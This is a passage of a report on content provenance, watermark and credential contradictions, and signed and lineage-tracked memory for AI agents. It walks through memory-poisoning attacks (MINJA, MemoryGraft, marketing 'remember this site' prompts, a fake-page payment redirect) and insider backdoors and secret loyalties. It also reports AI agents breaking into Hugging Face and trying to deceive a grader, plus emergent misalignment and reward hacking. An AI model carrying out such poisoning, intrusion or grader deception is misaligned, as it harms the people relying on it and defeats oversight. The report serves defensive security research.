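| 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% |

A viewer can infer almost nothing from a missing credential if only 10% of content is published with one. At 90% adoption, a missing credential would be a real warning, but only if the platform leaves credentials in place.

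Platforms often don't preserve provenance markers. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight major social platforms, and all eight removed the marker that disclosed its origin, according to the text reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube added a warning, which was hidden in the video's description.

A later test found better labeling. In March 2026, the publication Indicator found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled every image and video from OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognized. Meta AI writes the AI label into a file's ordinary metadata, and the other platforms may not have checked there.

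A platform can read a file's credential, show a label based on it and then delete the credential. Viewers then have to trust that the platform's label is accurate.

Users also remove credentials from files, often without knowing. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test on OpenAI's video generator Sora. The download button saved a video with its credential, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" saved it without one. Screenshots also omit the credential.

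When viewers do get a label, they may misread it. C2PA warns designers against a label that says only "Made with AI", because it doesn't distinguish a wholly generated picture from a photograph in which someone used AI to fix a small detail. A photographer who discloses a minor edit could then lose more trust than one who discloses nothing. The warning is design advice, not an experimental result, so it doesn't show how often viewers make this mistake.

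### When the credential and the watermark disagree

If a file loses its credentials, C2PA provides ways to find a copy stored elsewhere. An invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels or sound, can carry a reference to the stored copy. Fingerprinting finds the copy without altering the file, by matching the file's visible or audible features against a database. Unlike a hash, watermarks and fingerprints can survive resizing or a screenshot. But attackers can remove or forge watermarks, and fingerprint matches are only probable.

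AI companies also use watermarks to mark content directly as AI-generated. In *Advancing content provenance*, OpenAI concedes that its C2PA metadata "can be stripped" and announces that it is adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images.

A file's credential and watermark can contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with the model Stable Diffusion XL and watermarked each one. They then made two signed versions of every image, one with a credential that correctly identified it as AI-generated and one with a credential that listed only an edit in a photo program.

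All 1,000 files had valid signatures. When Nemecek and colleagues submitted one of the images to the Content Authenticity Initiative's site, the site showed it as AI-generated or human-edited depending on which credential was attached. It also showed a warning that the certificate's issuer was unrecognized, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. In C2PA's terms, the files were valid but not trusted. To avoid the warning, a forger would have to get a listed product to sign the file.

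C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) requires a program that generates an image to declare it as AI-made, so Nemecek and colleagues are only partly right that the specification permits signers to leave out AI origin. A standard manifest also needs a "created" or "opened" action, and their misleading example has neither. But a photo program that opens an existing image often can't know where it came from. It could truthfully record "opened" and then "edited by a human", and the viewer would get much the same false impression.

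Their solution is to check both signals and compare them. The watermark holds 256 bits, and the detector counts it as present if it recovers more than 75% of them correctly. An unmarked image should match about half by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 256) ≈ 3.1%,

if the bits are independent. The threshold is then eight standard deviations above chance, so false detections should be extremely rare. Marked images stayed above 90% even after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot. The combined check sorted all 3,500 test images correctly.

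That perfect score comes from favorable conditions. The test included no genuine photographs, and nobody tried to remove a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that AI tools can remove a broad class of watermarks, and once the watermark is gone, nothing contradicts the false credential.

A contradiction doesn't prove forgery, either. A person may have edited an AI-generated picture, in which case both signals are correct. Or an attacker may have copied an AI watermark onto a genuine news photo to discredit it. A contradiction is a good reason to investigate the file, but software that automatically labeled it "fake" would help attackers discredit real evidence.

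Other disagreements involve watermarks that point to a stored credential. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists dozens of combinations in a table, with an interpretation and a confidence level for each. If the embedded credential matches the file, the media validates with high confidence even when the watermark is undetectable. If the credential doesn't match and the watermark is undetectable, the verdict is "modified" at the lowest confidence, because the cause could be an attack or a harmless change.

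### Credentials on training data and agent inputs

Credentials can help people who assemble training data, and the May 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners recommends them for that purpose. The digitalSourceType field has separate values for AI-generated and AI-altered content, so a developer who wants to avoid synthetic images can discard both automatically. C2PA also defines optional entries for the model's name, the prompt and any reference images, which would help a developer trace data back to a faulty model.

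The filter only works on files that still have labels. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which just 18% of AI image generators used C2PA-style labeling. Suppose 20% of the images in a web crawl are AI-generated and a tenth of those still carry a label when the crawler finds them. Removing the labeled ones brings the share of AI images down to about 18.4%.

Filtering by source is hard because the trusted signer is normally a product. A newspaper and a propaganda site may use the same photo software and get the same signer. To tell them apart, the developer needs the optional identity information, which a propaganda site has little reason to add. A list of approved publishers would work better than a list of banned ones, but it would exclude most of the web.

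Developers also have to check credentials before they resize images or extract text, because both break the hard binding. They then have to save the result of the check in the dataset's own records.

Credentials don't determine whether a developer may train on a file. In January 2026, C2PA clarified that its specification contains no standard assertion about text and data mining. Earlier versions had one for AI training, but C2PA removed it in 2024. Publishers can still add a custom assertion, but other people's software may not be able to interpret it.

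Developers can't use any field in a content credential to determine whether a file is accurate. A filter that accepted only signed camera photos would keep a signed photo of a staged riot and reject an accurate AI-drawn diagram of the heart.

The same limit applies when an AI agent has to act on a file it receives. Suppose a customer sends a shop's refund agent a photo of a broken vase. A trusted camera credential would make a crude AI fake less likely, but the vase could belong to somebody else. Even with the credential, the photo could contain written instructions meant to manipulate the agent. Credentials can also contain text from strangers, such as captions and prompts, which the agent should treat as untrusted even when the signature is valid.

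An agent shouldn't rely on its own impression of a file. In a test reported by The Decoder, ChatGPT missed 92% of fake videos made by Sora, OpenAI's own video generator. Another chatbot, Grok, declared a Sora video authentic, saying it came from "Sora News", a program that doesn't exist. Ordinary software can check a file's signature and pass the result to the agent.

### Who should rely on credentials, and who has to add them

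Credentials are most convincing when a well-known publisher uses them to mark its own material, because the publisher has a reputation to protect and viewers already know whose credentials to expect. The British government began such a trial in 2026, which Government Communications' *Content Credentials* says is meant to help people recognize trusted government content. If a ministry signed every video and published it on a site that kept the credentials, viewers would have reason to suspect a supposed ministry video that lacked them.

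Supporters can also point to growing adoption. C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, and TikTok joined its steering committee in July 2026. Wider adoption would make missing credentials more informative. However, the Washington Post's test suggests that a platform's public support for the standard doesn't guarantee that credentials survive an upload.

The case for content credentials is weaker when a stranger offers a signed file as evidence. C2PA's explainer gives the example of a witness who films police violence, and suggests that the credential would improve the footage's chances of being admitted in court. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski et al., 2026) calls the standard promising but says that people should not yet rely on it for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures. The Nikon and Pixel forgeries support this caution,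 since a court case gives somebody a strong motive to repeat such an attack. Better cameras may eventually reduce the risk of forgery, but they can't detect whether a scene was staged. A court could still use the credential alongside testimony and other footage, as one piece of evidence that the file hasn't changed.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable way. Davies Meyer's *C2PA & Content Credentials*, a marketing agency's guide, gives August 2026 as the date from which the Act applies in practice. Content credentials are one way to provide the mark, but the Act doesn't prescribe C2PA. The requirement should make honest companies' AI output easier to filter. It will do less about people who run open models on their own machines and leave out the mark, and it doesn't apply to misleading photos from ordinary cameras.

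## Signed and traced memory in AI agents

Many AI agents keep notes from one conversation to the next so that users don't have to repeat a supplier's bank details or a preferred writing style. These notes are harder to vouch for than a digitally signed photograph, because the agent writes most of them itself, often by summarizing something a stranger wrote. A signature can show that the agent wrote a note and that nobody has changed it since, but not where the agent got the information.

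### How a sentence gets into memory and back out

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for attacks on agent memory, describes the cycle with two formulas. After session *t*, the system updates its memory *M* using the record of that session, *τₜ*, which includes everything the agent read:

*Mₜ* = *U*(*Mₜ*₋₁, *τₜ*).

Before each session, it looks up whatever seems relevant to the new request *xₜ*:

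*cₜ* = *ρ*(*Mₜ*₋₁, *xₜ*).

A web page that the agent reads in one session can therefore affect a later session in which nobody mentions the page.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways in which agents write to long-term memory:

- Someone tells the agent to remember something, and it stores what it was told.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save useful information, and the model decides what is useful.
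- The conversation ends or grows too long, and the model condenses it into a summary.
- The agent completes a task and saves the steps as a procedure to reuse.

In all but the first case, the model chooses the words, so the entry may not resemble its source. Dash and colleagues add that the instructions for summarizing typically don't include separating trusted sources from untrusted ones, and that systems usually store entries unchecked.

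Most systems find relevant memories by comparing the meaning of the request with the meaning of each entry, then paste the closest matches into the model's prompt. The model receives the prompt as a single sequence of tokens, in which a stored sentence can look much like an instruction from the user. Even a plain statement can affect what an agent does. If the memory says "Harlow Paper's account number is 7731", an agent that has to pay Harlow Paper may send the money to that account.

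### Getting the agent to write the poison

An attacker can plant a memory by editing the store directly, perhaps through a badly configured database. A signature check stops this if the attacker doesn't have the signing key. But the attacker can also get the agent to write the entry and sign it like any other memory, much as keyv's genuine release workflow attested to the attacker's commit.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, built an attack of this kind called MINJA, which needs nothing except ordinary questions. Suppose the attacker wants a hospital's agent to fetch patient B's prescription whenever someone asks for patient A's:

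1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds that A's data is now saved under B, so the agent should look up B.
2. The agent accepts this, begins its reasoning with "Data of A saved under B", and stores the question and reasoning as a past case.
3. The attacker asks similar questions with less and less of the added text. The agent retrieves the earlier cases as examples and keeps repeating the false step, until it does so in response to an ordinary question.
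4. Someone else asks about patient A. The agent retrieves the stored cases and follows their reasoning to B's records.

Dong and colleagues tested the MINJA attack on agents for online shopping, medical records and general questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, they got the malicious records into memory in 98.2% of attempts and produced the intended false reasoning in 76.8%. The attack assumes that all users share one memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that earlier attacks of this sort need access to the agent itself, and hence a user's login. The objection is good for a personal assistant but weaker for a system that hundreds of hospital staff share.

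*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) demonstrates an attack that plants false records of success in an agent's memory. The attacker writes a README file, the introductory document in a software project, that contains a block of code. When the agent runs the code, it builds a memory store that mixes records of ordinary past tasks with poisoned ones. The poisoned records recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, and label them "validated/safe". The agent later retrieves these records for similar tasks and tends to copy them.

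*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) reports as its main result that 10 poisoned records in a store of 110 made up 48% of the records retrieved. That share is high, but it doesn't measure how often the agent took harmful actions. The attack also requires an agent that runs code from a stranger's README, which is a more urgent security problem than poisoned memory. A separate signing service might catch this attack because the README's code builds the store directly, but it would not catch a version in which the agent read false reports of success and saved them in the normal way.

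Attacks also work on agents with more ordinary setups. Dash and colleagues tried six types of attack on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, and the average success rate was 50.46%. Agents that wrote and retrieved memories more readily were easier to attack. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten undefended agents and found that poisoned memories changed their answers to what the attacker wanted in 55% to 67% of cases. Poison that arrived through tools or other agents worked better than poison in user messages.

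False statements can poison an agent's memory even when they contain no instructions. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), false statements made up 1.2% of the store and cut an agent's accuracy on a memory test from 85% to 30%. A filter that looks for commands would miss them. The paper also tested ranking memories by a weighted sum of relevance and source trustworthiness, but the results were statistically indistinguishable from having no defence.

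### Companies that ask to be remembered

Companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants, mostly for marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, intended to influence what assistants remember. The prompts were typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and then something like "remember this site as a trusted source". One health service wanted assistants to remember it as a "source of expertise for future reference". Another company's prompt put a whole sales pitch into memory.

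The companies were legitimate businesses, including a security vendor, and some of the tools for making these buttons are free. Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviors in its own Copilot.

These buttons also expose a problem for provenance. The prompt arrives in the box where the user types, so a memory system could accurately record that it came through the user's account, even though a marketing department wrote it. Any defence that trusts all user input would then trust the advertisement. To prevent this, the assistant would have to treat text from a link as outside content.

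Dash and colleagues also point to memory-poisoning incidents that security researchers reported in Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock.

### SMSR: a signature and a vote

Sharma's defence, Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval (SMSR), has one component for each way of planting a memory. When the agent saves an entry, a signing service uses a secret key to compute a hash of the entry's content, session number and time. At retrieval, the system ignores every entry without a valid hash.

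The second component deals with poisoned entries that carry a valid hash. The system retrieves the 20 most relevant entries, draws five at random, and has the model answer from them. It does this five times. A second model labels each answer "correct", "malicious" or "neither", and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

| Attacker | Keyed hash | Sampling and vote |
|---|---|---|
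| Can write to the database but has no key | Stops the attack | Not needed |
| Gets the agent to save a few poisoned entries | No protection | Reduces the risk |
| Gets the agent to save many | No protection | Little or no protection |
| Has stolen the key | No protection | Little, since the attacker can add many entries |

In tests on 15 questions about company policy, the keyed hash cut the success rate of unsigned attacks from 93–100% to zero. Attacks using poison with a valid hash still succeeded 93–100% of the time.

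The sampling helps because a single poisoned entry among 20 has only a 5 in 20 chance of being in each draw. If the attacker needs to reach at least three of the five draws, the chance of success is at most

10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 10.4%.

Sharma measured 8.0% over 450 trials. In a separate test, where an attacker used ordinary questions to get a live agent to write poisoned entries to its memory, the attack's success rate fell from 65.3% to 5.3%.

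The protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds entries. The bound rises to 40.2% with two poisoned entries among the 20, and to 68.4% with three. The protection is also weaker in small stores. With ten genuine memories, attacks succeeded 37.8% of the time with one poisoned entry and 92.7% of the time with three.

The judge is a bigger difficulty because it relied on a known correct answer and a known malicious one for each test question, and a real company has no such answer key. If a judge could recognize a false policy without an answer key, the system could reject that answer and skip the vote. The bound also assumes that a malicious answer needs three votes, but with three possible labels it could tie for first with two.

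Sampling can also leave out legitimate memories. A supplier's account number that appears in only one entry has the same 25% chance of being in a given draw as a lone poisoned entry. Sharma reports that accuracy on harmless questions fell only from 90% to 85%, but this result seems to come from the ten-memory store, where each entry had a 50% chance of being drawn.

Each question takes ten model calls instead of one. Sharma also advises changing the key every 30 to 90 days. Each change invalidates all earlier memories, so an agent would lose its history unless somebody signed the old entries again.

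### MemLineage: recording what each memory came from

Neither part of SMSR records where the agent got its information. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) adds that record. The writer signs each entry, and the system enters it in a Merkle-tree log like those Sigstore uses. The signed entry also lists its "parents", the earlier entries the model had in view when it wrote this one, with a weight from 0 to 1 for how much each parent influenced the new entry.

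Each entry gets a risk level *r*, from 0 for trusted material, such as the user's own statements, to 3 for outside content such as web pages. A new entry *c* takes the highest risk level among the parents *p* whose weight *w* exceeds a threshold *θ*:

*r*(*c*) = max {*r*(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *θ*}.

This resembles Biba's low-water mark policy, with the level attached to the memory instead of the program. A web page's risk level passes to a summary of it, then to a summary of that summary, and so on, if every link in the chain exceeds the threshold.

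The agent can still use risky memories to answer questions. But before the agent takes a sensitive action, such as making a payment or sending an e-mail, a separate program checks the memories that the action relies on. If any of them derives from outside content, the program can refuse the action or ask the user.

### A payment that relies on a web page

Suppose a fake web page announces that Harlow Paper has moved its business to account 7731:

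1. A company's agent reads the page while researching suppliers.
2. It saves a summary, "Harlow Paper's account number is 7731", and signs it.
3. Three weeks later, an employee asks the agent to pay Harlow Paper's invoice. The agent retrieves the summary but not the page.
4. The agent proposes a transfer to account 7731.

| | Signature checking alone | Lineage tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of the summary | The agent, confirmed | The agent, confirmed |
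| Changes since signing | None | None |
| Recorded source | None | An outside web page |
| Risk level | Trusted | 3 |
| Result | The payment goes through | The system refuses or asks the user |

Ouyang and Hou ran almost the same test, with sending an e-mail as the sensitive action. Signature checking alone treated the summary as trusted and let the e-mail go out, while MemLineage blocked it.

Most of the MemLineage results come from scripted attacks with fixed outcomes, which show that the mechanism works as designed but don't give a realistic success rate. When the test was repeated with live models and no defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the e-mail in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. Neither sent it under MemLineage, though with so few trials the true rate could still be well above zero.

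The payment tests of MemLineage used six task pairs from AgentDojo, a public test of agent security, and an agent deliberately set up to trust tool outputs. The attacker's transfer went through in all six cases with signature checking alone and in none with MemLineage. However, when MemLineage refused the transfer, the agent completed only two of the six user tasks. It completed four when MemLineage instead replaced the attacker's account or amount with the one on a trusted bill. The benchmark supplied those trusted values, so a real company would need its own authenticated source, such as a bank's invoice system. AgentDojo doesn't carry memories between sessions, so these tests cover the final check more than the lineage.

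Writing and checking entries takes very little computing time. Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7 milliseconds, while a call to a large model usually takes at least 100 milliseconds.

### How the poison can lose its label

Lineage protects the payment only if the system records the link to the web page. Ouyang and Hou found three ways to break that link:

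- **Missing parent.** The agent saves the summary without listing the page as a parent. By default, MemLineage trusts entries with no known parents.
- **Diluted influence.** The attacker gets the page's weight down to 0.2 while trusted parents keep high weights. With a threshold of 0.3, the system ignores the page.
- **Long chains.** The agent summarizes its summaries, and the model that scores influence becomes less confident each time. If the weights start at 0.9 and fall by 30% per step, the fifth is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, which is below 0.3, so the fifth summary counts as trusted.

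The simplest scoring method avoids the last two problems by giving every entry in view a weight of 1, but then a harmless note can become untrusted just because a web page was open at the same time. A stricter setting deals with missing parents by refusing any sensitive action that relies on an entry without parents, but this would also block a payment based on a reminder the user gave the agent directly.

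### What lineage blocks wrongly

If the Harlow Paper announcement had been genuine, the lineage record would look the same, so MemLineage would block the payment just as it blocks the fraud. Ouyang and Hou report no wrongly blocked actions in four harmless workflows, but none tested this case, because two relied only on trusted memories and the other two used outside content to answer questions, which MemLineage always allows.

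In a test of 13 actions where trusted and untrusted material appeared together, a rule that treated everything in view as untrusted blocked all 13. Checking each detail separately, such as the recipient and the amount, allowed nine and still blocked every value the attacker supplied.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) has better evidence on the drawbacks. Motwani simulated 60 sessions of office work with six current models, using a defence with the same general approach as MemLineage. Each run included 30 planted items meant to redirect payments, change contacts or send data to outsiders. It also included 15 legitimate facts from outside, such as a supplier's real bank details.

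Without a defence, the planted items succeeded 2% of the time with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 93% with Llama 4 Maverick, with the other models in between. Motwani then labelled each memory to show the models whether to trust it. Success fell to 1% or less for four of the models, but GPT-6.1 Terra still acted on 15% of the planted items and Llama on 67%. When software outside the model enforced the labels, planted items succeeded only if the simulated user approved them.

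With no attacker present, enforcement reduced the share of requests that the agents completed correctly without help from between 89% and 100%, depending on the model, to 86% for every model. The user had to step in on the other 15 of 105 requests, about 14%, to confirm or supply a legitimate outside fact. The system then treated that fact as the user's own statement and did not ask about it again, so the burden on the user depends on how many outside facts an agent needs, not how often it uses them. This burden could be greater in practice because the simulated user always knew the right answer.

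A real user might also approve a fraud. When the simulated user accepted half of the bad confirmation requests, attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time. A user whom the agent asks to confirm Harlow Paper's account might look it up on the same fake page. Calling a number already on file would be safer.

Lineage can become inaccurate when an agent consolidates its memory. In one of Motwani's setups, the system could merge the user's own statement with an untrusted note about the same subject, and the merged entry inherited the untrusted label. Careful models then asked the user for the same detail again. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate prevented this.

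Lineage is also useful after an attack. Motwani tried to retract the sources of planted items that an agent had saved to memory. Without source labels, 67% to 93% of the items remained, because the agent's notes didn't record where their content came from. With labels, none remained. Motwani didn't measure how many good memories the retraction also removed.

### Signing each change to a memory

Some systems also adjust a memory's weight, which affects how readily they retrieve it, based on how useful it has been. An attacker with database access could make a false memory more prominent without changing any memory's text. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) describes a system that signs these adjustments. Each signature covers the memory's identity, the old weight and the new one, and each change links to the previous one, so an unsigned edit breaks the chain. Each change took about 5 milliseconds and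 just under 1 kilobyte of storage.

MutMem also keeps suspected poison instead of deleting it and adds a signed label such as "poison_likely". Later evidence can reverse the label, but the earlier judgment stays on record. In a test with 100 target questions, poison reached the top five results for 94 of them when the system ignored the labels and for none when it used them. Accuracy under attack rose from 40% to 65%.

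But a detector found the poison, not the signatures. It looked for groups of passages that began with the same unusual wording, which an attacker could vary. Saidi acknowledges this limit, writing that the system "does not prove that remembered content is true".

### Revoked memories that stay in use

A memory can also be genuine and correct when the agent saves it but become wrong later. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, and found the research weak on memory integrity and the revocation of agents' permissions. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, September 2026) tested what happens when a memory system marks an old policy as revoked but keeps it as a record.

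Five memory systems received an old policy and its replacement. In one case, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new one prohibited that. An agent then had to make a decision that depended on the policy. It saw the text of both policies but not their dates or status.

Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its usual filter switched off both returned the revoked policy along with the new one, and both ranked the revoked policy first in every scenario. Across nine models, agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling them to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, since they couldn't tell which policy was outdated. Filtering out revoked records before the agent saw them reduced the rate to zero.

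With its default settings, mem0 hid records that carried an expiry mark, and two other systems deleted the old policy, so Shen and colleagues go too far in saying that no system enforces revocation by default. But when the researchers supplied ordinary text saying that a policy had changed, none of these three systems recorded the revocation in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti recorded it in four, and Zep, a related system, in six. Zep didn't report to applications which records it had revoked.

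Signature and lineage checks can't detect that a record is out of date. A company's old policy passes both because the company did write it, nobody has altered it, and it wasn't derived from an untrusted source. Each time the system retrieves a record, it needs to check whether the record is still current.

Shen and colleagues built a guard that removes records the memory system has marked as revoked, then looks for contradictions among the rest and withholds the older record. The first step caught every marked record in the main test, but the second is less reliable. On Zep, the guard caught only 4 of 14 revoked records, and on several systems it also withheld some current ones. An early version inferred which record was older from the order of the search results. On one system without dates, it hid the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

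Revocation also has to cover anything the agent derived from the old record. If the agent wrote a checklist when the old policy required only one reviewer, the checklist is a separate entry with its own valid signature, and revoking the policy doesn't change it. A system with lineage records could find the checklist from the old policy and flag it for human review.

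## Which alignment threats each mechanism addresses

A model is aligned if it pursues the goals that its developers and users intend. Engineers designed most provenance schemes to catch tampering, which is only one of several ways in which a model or agent can end up working against the people who rely on it. This table sets six mechanisms against seven threats:

| Threat | Signed weights | Build provenance | Data records | Training proofs | Content credentials | Memory lineage |
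|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the weights after release | Prevents | No effect | No effect | Prevents | No effect | No effect |
| An insider plants a secret loyalty | Helps trace | Helps trace | Helps trace | Helps trace | No effect | No effect |
| Outsiders poison the training data | No effect | No effect | Helps trace | Helps trace | No effect | No effect |
| A model inherits traits from another model | Helps trace | No effect | Helps trace | Helps trace | Helps trace | No effect |
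| Honest training produces misaligned goals | No effect | Helps trace | Helps trace | Helps trace | No effect | No effect |
| Someone steers an agent through its memory | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevents |
| AI agents misuse valid credentials | Helps trace | Helps trace | Helps trace | Helps trace | No effect | Helps trace |

"Prevents" means the mechanism stops the usual form of the threat, as long as someone checks the evidence and rejects whatever fails. "Helps trace" means the mechanism can't stop the threat but helps investigators find the source once they suspect a problem. Build provenance here includes records of who changed the source code of packages and training programs. Training proofs include replays, zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware.

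### Swapped weights and planted memories

Signing makes swapped weights detectable, because the attacker's file has a different hash. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting advanced models from tampering, calls signed checkpoints and checksums the most promising defence against an attacker who trains a poisoned copy and replaces the real model with it. A training proof can also expose a swap if it ends with a hash of the finished weights, as a Witnesses tape does. The other four mechanisms don't cover the weight file.

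Most people who use a large commercial model never have its weights, so they can't check them. Banerjee and Aarne want the operator to compare the running model's hash with a reference hash at regular intervals, ideally through hardware, and to require several people to approve each deployment. They also warn that someone could swap the system prompt instead. A malicious prompt might contain the trigger for a backdoor, and the weights would still match the reference hash.

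Lineage protects memory roughly as signing protects weights. It protects the agent's actions more than its answers, and it fails if the link to the original source is missing. The other mechanisms have no effect on attacks on memory because the attacker hasn't touched the model, its software or its training data. A content credential may even authenticate the photo that carries the attacker's instructions.

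For the same reason, replacing an agent's model doesn't remove a planted memory, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out. The paper also gives an example of two classes of agents that pass malicious text to each other. The text would die out within either class alone, but messages between the classes raise the overall growth factor to 1.092, and any factor above 1 means the spread sustains itself. Isolating the agents from outsiders and limiting what they store lowers the factor to 0.381. The inputs are assumptions, so the example doesn't show how fast a real attack would spread, but it suggests that labels on memories work best alongside limits on where the memories can travel.

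### Secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage, which makes the model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it work for somebody else. They describe three kinds of subversion:

- **Ideological bias**, such as a consistent slant towards one government. Evaluators can find this by asking many political questions.
- **Basic backdoors**, which stay dormant until a trigger appears.
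- **Secret loyalties**, in which the model schemes for the attacker across many situations and needs no trigger.

A backdoor and a secret loyalty differ mostly in how capable the model is. The same poisoned data that gives one model a crude bias might lead a more capable one to plan, adapt and avoid detection. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time couldn't yet scheme for an attacker but might be able to soon. Models may now be closer to that point. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 planned for days and tried to deceive a grader, although they weren't serving an outside attacker.

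Foreign states are the most likely attackers in this account, followed by insiders. Post-training data (the smaller, mostly private datasets that shape a model's behavior late in training) is hard for outsiders to access. An insider can access it and study the company's filters before writing poisoned data to get past them. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives, who may be able to override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers attract less attention and work with the data and weights every day.

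The evidence for all this is weaker than the report's tone suggests. Its main real-world example is the "Basilisk Venom" case, which it treats as a successful backdoor in DeepSeek's R1, although nobody has inspected R1's training data. The argument that secret loyalties are a threat depends on laboratory attacks and on reasoning about who would want them.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping a full history of a model by storing some or all of the following at every training step: the weights before and after, the gradients, the optimizer state, the settings, the random seeds and the data. They concede that storage would be a major bottleneck. Witnesses avoids this bottleneck by storing short fingerprints, but nobody has tried it on very large models.

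Suppose that a company had such a history anyway, and that an engineer with permission to prepare post-training data wanted the model to favor a foreign government. How much the history would expose depends on the method:

| What the insider does | What the records show | Does this expose the insider? |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the finished weights | A hash that doesn't match | Yes, if somebody else checks |
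| Trains on undeclared data | Replayed steps that fail | Probably, if the data affects many steps |
| Weakens the data filter | A change to the filter under the engineer's name | Only if a reviewer sees its purpose or a test catches it |
| Submits disguised poison in the normal way | An approved dataset with the right hash | No |
| Gets an executive to grant an exception | An authorized exception, or nothing | Only if an outsider sees the log |

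To detect weakened filters, Banerjee and Aarne propose planting samples known to be malicious and checking whether the filter still removes them. Disguised poison, like that in the *Phantom Transfer* attack, is much harder to filter. Banerjee and Aarne also cite work on "inductive backdoors", where a model infers both the trigger and the bad behavior from examples that contain neither. An auditor could then have all the documents the engineer submitted and still find nothing wrong with any of them.

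Four mechanisms help after someone discovers the loyalty. A signature identifies the account that approved the release, build provenance shows who changed the training code, and data records show who supplied which examples. A training proof gives some assurance that those examples were in the run and that the insider didn't add many others. Investigators who knew whom the model favored could look for changes by the few people who had both access and a motive. The risk of being caught this way might deter some insiders, though a careful one would try to use a colleague's account. Content credentials and memory lineage have no effect because the insider needs neither signed media nor the agent's memory.

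Executives are harder to catch because the company keeps the records. If a chief executive can have logging switched off for one training run, the remaining logs will be accurate but incomplete. Two-person approval helps only if executives can't waive it, and a log helps more if an outside party holds a copy. Even a clear record might not lead to a conviction in the United States. Banerjee and Aarne believe no court has tested whether the country's main computer-crime law covers employees who subvert a model using their legitimate access.

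### Poisoned data and inherited traits

Data records prevent one form of outside poisoning, in which a page changes after the curator hashed it. They get the weaker value in the table because the poison is often there from the start, in which case the records only help developers find and remove it. A training proof adds evidence that the model trained on the documents in question. A signature on the weights contains no information about the data, and build provenance covers only the code. Content credentials don't stop a deliberate attacker, who can leave them off. Memory lineage applies to what an agent reads later.

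Filters would have to be extremely accurate to make the records unnecessary. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. If 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each can plant a backdoor, the attacker needs 250,000 documents in the raw data for 250 to survive, which is about 288 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the total. The calculation extrapolates from a result for simple backdoors in much smaller models, and publishing 250,000 documents unnoticed would be a lot of work. But it also assumes that the filter never discards good text, and real filters discard some.

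When a model picks up hidden traits from another model's output, investigators most need records of which model generated that output. Signed weights help if the maker links the new model's signature to the older model, and a training proof helps confirm which synthetic data was used in training. Content credentials can also name the model that produced an image. In this case, the people making the data usually have no reason to hide its origin, so the labels are more likely to be present. Build provenance and memory lineage don't record which model wrote a training example.

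Banerjee and Aarne point out that a company could unknowingly spread a secret loyalty this way by training each new model on text from a compromised older one. The company would need to have kept the records from the beginning, before it had any reason to suspect the older model.

### Misalignment without an attacker

Provenance helps least against misalignment that arises without an attack. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

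In a comparison experiment, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the user gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as a computer security class. The model trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned, so whether the training did harm depended on the stated reason for the code. A data record could correctly list the source, license and hash of every example in both datasets, and a developer reading it still could not predict which dataset would cause broad misalignment.

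A second route to misalignment is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the designers of a task didn't intend. In reinforcement learning, a program grades the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well, so a grader that the model can fool will teach it to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025):

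1. They gave a partly trained model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks.
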